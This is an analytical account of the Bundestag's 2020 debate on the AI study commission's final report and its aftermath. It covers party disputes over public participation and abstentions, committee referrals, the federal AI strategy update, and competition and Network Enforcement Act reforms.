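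The talks have been slow. *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) is the federal government's answer to questions from AfD members. In their preface, the questioners write that a group of government experts under the UN weapons convention is still negotiating how to define autonomous weapons and whether strict bans are necessary. This was more than five years after the debate, which supports Sitte's impatience. It also suggests that a clearer statement in the report would have changed little, since a ban requires a definition and the experts were still working on one.

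### When the public got a say

Sitte accused the commission's majority of delaying public participation for at least a year and a half, until there were results, and said this must never happen again in a study commission. This time she had support from other groups. Brandenburg, who spoke just before her, had said that more participation would have been good, and he applauded her criticism. Christmann, who spoke next, said the online consultation had come much too late.

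Brandenburg complained that after two years of talking about high technology, the commission had produced 800 pages of paper, which he called low technology. He joked that if he were an AI, he would not even be able to read it. He traced the problem to the resolution that set up the commission, and thought the report was designed as a handout for parliament.

The commission described its own conduct more favourably, writing in its summary that there had been cross-party agreement on involving the public. It made the experts' presentations available and published a summary after each phase of project group work. In spring 2020 it opened an online platform where citizens could talk to each other and to commission members. The pandemic then prevented the focus groups from taking place.

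These dates largely support Sitte. The commission first met in September 2018, about eighteen months before the platform opened. Most of that delay came before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain it. The project group on business had also finished summarizing its preliminary results in December 2019. But Sitte's claim that the public was consulted only after the results is too strong. The groups on work, mobility and media had not finished by the spring of 2020, and the business group wanted to use the consultation to collect ideas for ambitious AI projects that would benefit society.

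None of the later speakers disputed that the consultation came late, but Sauer defended the report's usefulness to the public. He called it well written, noted that every project group's part had a summary, and said that only about 500 of the pages were the commission's own text. Röspel praised the commission's work in the debate, but he evidently thought people needed more help with the report, since he and Schröder published their shorter version the same month.

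### The AfD's approval and the Left's abstention

The speakers gave three different accounts of what the AfD had done. Felser said his group had approved the report in the end and attached several additional votes, although he regarded the text as the lowest common denominator. Sauer said the commission had "lost" both the AfD and the Left, then corrected himself and said they had left of their own accord. Kluckert (FDP) said the AfD backed the report but had practically refused to work on it. She said it had not written a line or taken part in a discussion in the project group she led.

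Felser was right about the vote. Hoffmann's article also lists the AfD among the groups that approved the report, and Kluckert confirmed this even while attacking the AfD. Sauer probably meant the dissenting opinions, because he then complained that the Left and the AfD had contributed substantially to more than 90 pages of them. Kluckert's charge was about the AfD's effort in one of six project groups, so it could be true even though the AfD voted for the report. Jongen called out "Unbelievable!" when she made it, but neither he nor Felser had another turn to speak, and the Bundestag's stenographic record is not enough to show who was right.

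Sauer reproached the Left for its dissenting votes, although he had signed the CDU/CSU's dissent on data himself and the SPD, the FDP and the Greens had also written dissents. Jan Korte of the Left called out that stating one's own opinion was part of the job, and his colleague Jessica Tatti added that their group was not obliged to agree with Sauer on everything.

Kluckert's criticism went furthest. She grouped the Left and the AfD under the hashtag "horseshoe", after the theory that the far left and the far right resemble each other. She said the Left had refused the compromise even though the commission had taken up many of its demands, and that the party should remember its own unwillingness to observe democratic customs the next time it criticized the United States.

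The point about demands has some merit. A footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the business group's December summary, records that a minority wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good. The footnote does not name the minority, but this was Sitte's concern. The final text calls for strategic support for uses of AI that promise a benefit to society *or* lasting potential to create economic value. A member who had wanted only the first half could see that as a concession, as Kluckert did, or as a win for economic interests, as Sitte did. Abstaining is a normal way for a group to express Sitte's view and hardly shows contempt for democracy.

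Durz (CDU/CSU) was milder and more consistent than Sauer. He found the Left's dissenting votes entirely acceptable, but could not understand why a group that had taken part in seeking a compromise would not approve the result. He asked where it would lead if parties no longer stood up for compromise. Korte replied that people were allowed their own opinion. Biadacz said he would have accepted a yes or a no, but he objected to the Left's abstention because making a choice was also part of democracy.

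The four critics wanted different things from the Left. All came from the CDU/CSU and the FDP, and the SPD and the Greens did not join the criticism. Korte told Biadacz that the abstention seemed to be a trauma for him, and when Biadacz mentioned it again, Tatti told him that everybody had noticed by now. Biadacz finished by saying that people were at the centre. Korte asked whether he could say more about the abstention, and Schäuble then closed the debate.

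## How the item was closed and what the committees did next

Biadacz, the last speaker, said that "final report" was the wrong name because the future began with it. According to the Bundestag's record, Schäuble then closed the item in three sentences. He said that the groups had cast their differing votes inside the study commission, that no motions were before the plenary, and that the Bundestag had thereby taken note of the report.

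The plenary took note of the report without a vote. Because no group had asked for anything more, debating the report was enough. The next item was the AfD's motion against the lockdown. The agenda already included a proposal to refer that motion to the committees on health, the interior and legal affairs, although the groups still disagreed about which committee should lead. Any group could also have proposed referring the report, or tabled a motion to adopt some of its recommendations, but none did, including the groups whose speakers had just praised it.

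### What a referral would have required

A referral obliges a committee to work on a paper and report back. The AfD's motion for a central AI campus, which Jongen had brought up in the debate, went through these steps, according to the Bundestag's *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021):

1. On 17 September 2020 the plenary debated the motion and referred it to the research committee as lead. The committees on the interior, on culture and media, and on the Digital Agenda were to advise.
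2. On 18 November the three advising committees voted on the motion, and each recommended rejecting it.
3. The research committee discussed the motion the same day, questioned the government and also voted for rejection.
4. A rapporteur from each of the six groups signed a written report with a recommendation for the plenary. The Bundestag published it in June 2021.

The other five groups opposed the AfD's motion in all four committees, but the AfD still got a written record of every group's position and of the government's answers. When the plenary only takes note of a paper, no committee has to put it on the agenda, and no group has to explain which recommendations it would carry out.

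A referral also gives a parliamentary group some leverage over a slow committee. Under § 62 (2) of the Rules of Procedure, the group can demand a report on the state of the deliberations ten sitting weeks after the referral. The first of two committee papers titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (Bundestag, 2024) describes how the CDU/CSU did this in the next electoral term. The plenary had referred the group's motion on AI in September 2023. The CDU/CSU asked for an expert hearing in October, sent two reminders in February and then invoked § 62 (2). The research committee discussed the demand on 10 April 2024. The SPD said that nobody had curtailed the CDU/CSU's rights, since the groups had provisionally agreed on a hearing date. But they had agreed on it only that day, so the pressure probably helped. The committee held the hearing on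 15 May.

Still, a referral might not have made much difference to the study commission's report. In the 2017–2021 term the Digital Agenda committee had the lead on four papers, all on digital or data strategy. It took note of all four on 19 May 2021, according to the committee's review of its term, the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021). One of them, the government's plan for carrying out its digital policy, had been with the committee since February 2019. The committee held a public hearing with experts on another, the government's data strategy, 13 days after its referral, but then took note of it like the rest.

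The Bundestag can also refer papers to committees late. Its *Stenografischer Bericht 194. Sitzung* (2020) has an entry for such referrals on 25 November 2020, less than three weeks after the debate. No later referral of the study commission's report is known, and the report is not among the four papers for which the Digital Agenda committee was the lead committee.

### Kolbe's appeal and the Digital Agenda committee

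Kolbe had urged each specialist committee to read the report and act on it quickly. Without a referral, the committees could do this under § 62 (1), which lets them take up matters in their own field on their own initiative. The Digital Agenda committee used that right in almost every sitting, often to question ministers. It also invited advisory bodies to present their work, including the German Ethics Council, the government's Data Ethics Commission and the expert commission that reports each year on German research and innovation.

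The study commission is not on that list, and the Bundestag's review does not mention its report. On the day of the handover, the committee held a public hearing on data sovereignty and GAIA-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure.

The committee may still have considered the report. The review's list of self-initiated business is a selection, according to its table of contents, and 74 of the committee's 85 sittings were closed to the public. The committee may also have seen little need for a presentation. Of the fifteen speakers on 5 November, seven were full members of the committee, including Durz, its deputy chair, and two more were substitutes. These nine already knew the report and could bring it up when useful.

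An earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, had recommended the standing committee on digital policy. That commission finished its work in 2013, and the Bundestag set up the committee in the following term. In the questions reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), however, the Greens wrote that the federal government had never taken up the commission's recommendations, and they partly blamed this for years of standstill in digital policy. Both accounts can be true, because the Bundestag can create a committee on its own, but most of what a study commission recommends needs the government's help.

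### The research committee's discussion

The research committee did discuss the report on 18 November, 13 days after the plenary debate. It included the report in its deliberations on the AfD's campus motion, but voted only on the motion. The rapporteurs were Steier, who had sat on the commission, and five speakers from the plenary debate (Röspel, Jongen, Brandenburg, Sitte and Christmann), so the commission's members were largely reviewing their own work.

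The Left had abstained on the report, yet it made some of the most specific use of it. According to the Bundestag's account, it supported three recommendations:

- a fund for social innovation
- a system in which patients could release health data for research voluntarily, in stages, and withdraw their consent
- a legal duty on media platforms, especially social networks, to give researchers access to data

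It rejected the use of learners' personal data for individual AI analyses, on which it had written a dissenting vote.

The CDU/CSU praised the balance between responsibility and opportunity and repeated Schön's argument about public opinion, but it attributed Bitkom's figures for 2017 and 2018 to 2018 and 2020.

The FDP complained that the word "risk" appeared in the report twice as often as "opportunity". It also wanted any future commission to decide at the start whether it was writing for parliament or for the outside world, and to budget for both if in doubt. This was a practical response to Brandenburg's complaint about the report's 800 pages. The FDP did see one benefit even if nobody read the report, because every group now had someone who had studied AI seriously.

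The Greens were unhappy with the commission's work on research. They had wanted a separate project group for it, but got a kind of task force that could not invite outside experts. As a result, they said, nobody had analysed in detail where German AI research was strong or weak.

The AfD and the SPD had the sharpest exchange. The AfD called discussions of non-discriminatory algorithms and sustainability ideologically motivated. The SPD replied that all the other members had discussed discrimination intensively to prevent surveillance on the Chinese model. It also called an AfD dissenting vote intolerable, saying that the vote attributed lower IQs to asylum seekers with degrees than to German pupils at intermediate secondary schools.

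The SPD defended the commission's dealings with the public by saying the commission's critics had not defined "public" or the kind of participation they wanted. This defence did not answer the complaint that the consultation came too late.

### The FDP's attempt to put recommendations to a vote

In spring 2021 the FDP tabled a motion on better conditions for AI, which the plenary referred to the research committee on 16 April. Several of the motion's eighteen demands, as summarised by the committee in the Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), follow the study commission's interim recommendations, which the Greens had quoted in their questions to the government a year earlier. The demand on competition law, which matches almost word for word, calls for better control over one's own data, clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms and more legal certainty for companies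 that cooperate. The demands on start-ups and on licence-free, machine-readable public data are also very close to the commission's wording, and the FDP extended a recommendation on training in healthcare to all fields that use AI.

This motion gave the groups a chance to vote on some of the commission's proposals outside the commission. All the other groups voted against it on 5 May. The SPD said the government was already meeting a number of the demands, citing teacher training and support for smaller companies. The Greens criticised the lack of a European initiative and were surprised that the FDP wanted extra regulation. Governing groups routinely reject opposition motions, and this one contained much besides the commission's proposals, so the vote does not show that anyone had changed their mind about those proposals. It does show that approving them in the commission did little to commit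 the groups afterwards.

The Greens used the report differently at the same meeting, citing its recommendation to strengthen the role of women in AI education and asking what part this would play in a new programme for universities. The recorded answer was that the research ministry's funding had created 45 professorships that were now filled, 25 of them by women, but it did not address the programme. Still, the question shows how an opposition group could use a recommendation, even one the Bundestag had not adopted, to press the government to explain itself.

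### The government's AI strategy

In April 2020, while the commission was still working, the federal government gave a single answer to 25 of the Greens' 30 questions, including one about which of the commission's recommendations it rejected. It declined to comment on interim findings because doing so would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate and the update of its own AI strategy. It promised that all available reports and recommendations would go into that update, which it hoped to finish by the middle of the year.

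The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December, five weeks after the handover. On 5 May 2021 the government told the research committee that it had followed the commission's work attentively and had already taken its recommendations into account. According to the Bundestag's account, the government did not name any recommendation that had changed the strategy.

The delay makes the claim more plausible, since officials had time to read the final report and had known many of the interim findings for months. The commission's priorities also overlap with those of the update. The update emphasised sustainability, climate protection and fighting pandemics, and the SPD was pleased that points the commission had debated intensively were now prominent. The report may have influenced this emphasis, but the government also listed seven expert forums that had contributed to the update, one of them on the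 environment and climate. The report did not lead to the largest change, an increase in planned federal spending on AI from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. The coalition's leaders had decided on that increase on 3 June 2020, almost five months before the commission delivered its report.

Bitkom (2020) criticised the update on the day the cabinet adopted it. Berg said it lacked clear priorities and that its many projects lacked the targets needed to measure success later. Without those targets, it is also hard to check what became of the commission's recommendations.

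Spending was also slow. The Greens told the research committee that the government had spent only €137 million in 2020, and that at this rate the €5 billion would last 35 years. The government replied that cash spending in the first year of a programme is usually about a tenth of the total. In June 2024 the Greens, by then in government, said that only half of the €5 billion had gone into AI.

### Durz's two laws

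Durz had told the plenary that the coalition was already carrying out recommendations. One of his two examples was the reform of competition law, which he hoped to see by Christmas 2020. It took effect on 19 January 2021. A new § 19a lets the Federal Cartel Office identify companies of paramount importance across markets and ban them from certain practices, such as favouring their own services. This fits the commission's call for clear rules for dominant platforms.

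However, the report cannot have caused the reform, because the economics ministry published a draft in January 2020 and the cabinet adopted the bill in September, before the commission finished. The project group on business published its interim recommendation in December 2019, only about a month before the ministry's draft, too late to have prompted a bill of that size. The commission and the government were pursuing similar changes, and Durz described this as implementation.

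Durz's other example was a research clause in the Network Enforcement Act, which required large social networks to deal with complaints about unlawful content. The report could have influenced this clause, which was evidently not yet secure in November 2020, when Durz said the coalition groups would do everything they could to get it into the law. The Bundestag passed the amended Act in May 2021, and the clause, § 5a, took effect on 28 June. Durz linked it to the report in his speech, and the Left had pointed to the same recommendation in the research committee. The clause is therefore the best candidate for a recommendation that became law, though the commission was not alone in wanting data for researchers.

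The clause was also narrower than Durz had asked for. It entitled researchers to information about how networks automatically detect content for removal, and about the spread of posts that users had complained about or the network had removed or blocked. Durz had wanted scholars to be able to study polarisation, much of which comes from legal posts. Germany repealed most of the Act in May 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act took over its role.

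### The next electoral term

The CDU/CSU's AI motion of 2023 was an obvious occasion to return to the report, but neither of the two committee papers on the motion mentions the study commission. The plenary referred the motion to six committees, and Christmann and Sitte, who had both sat on the study commission, were among the research committee's rapporteurs. The motion called for more computing power for start-ups, and for the state to act as an early customer for German AI companies, much as Kluckert had proposed in 2020. According to the Bundestag's account of the final discussion in June 2024, the groups argued about the government's 2018 strategy and a recent OECD report on AI in Germany.
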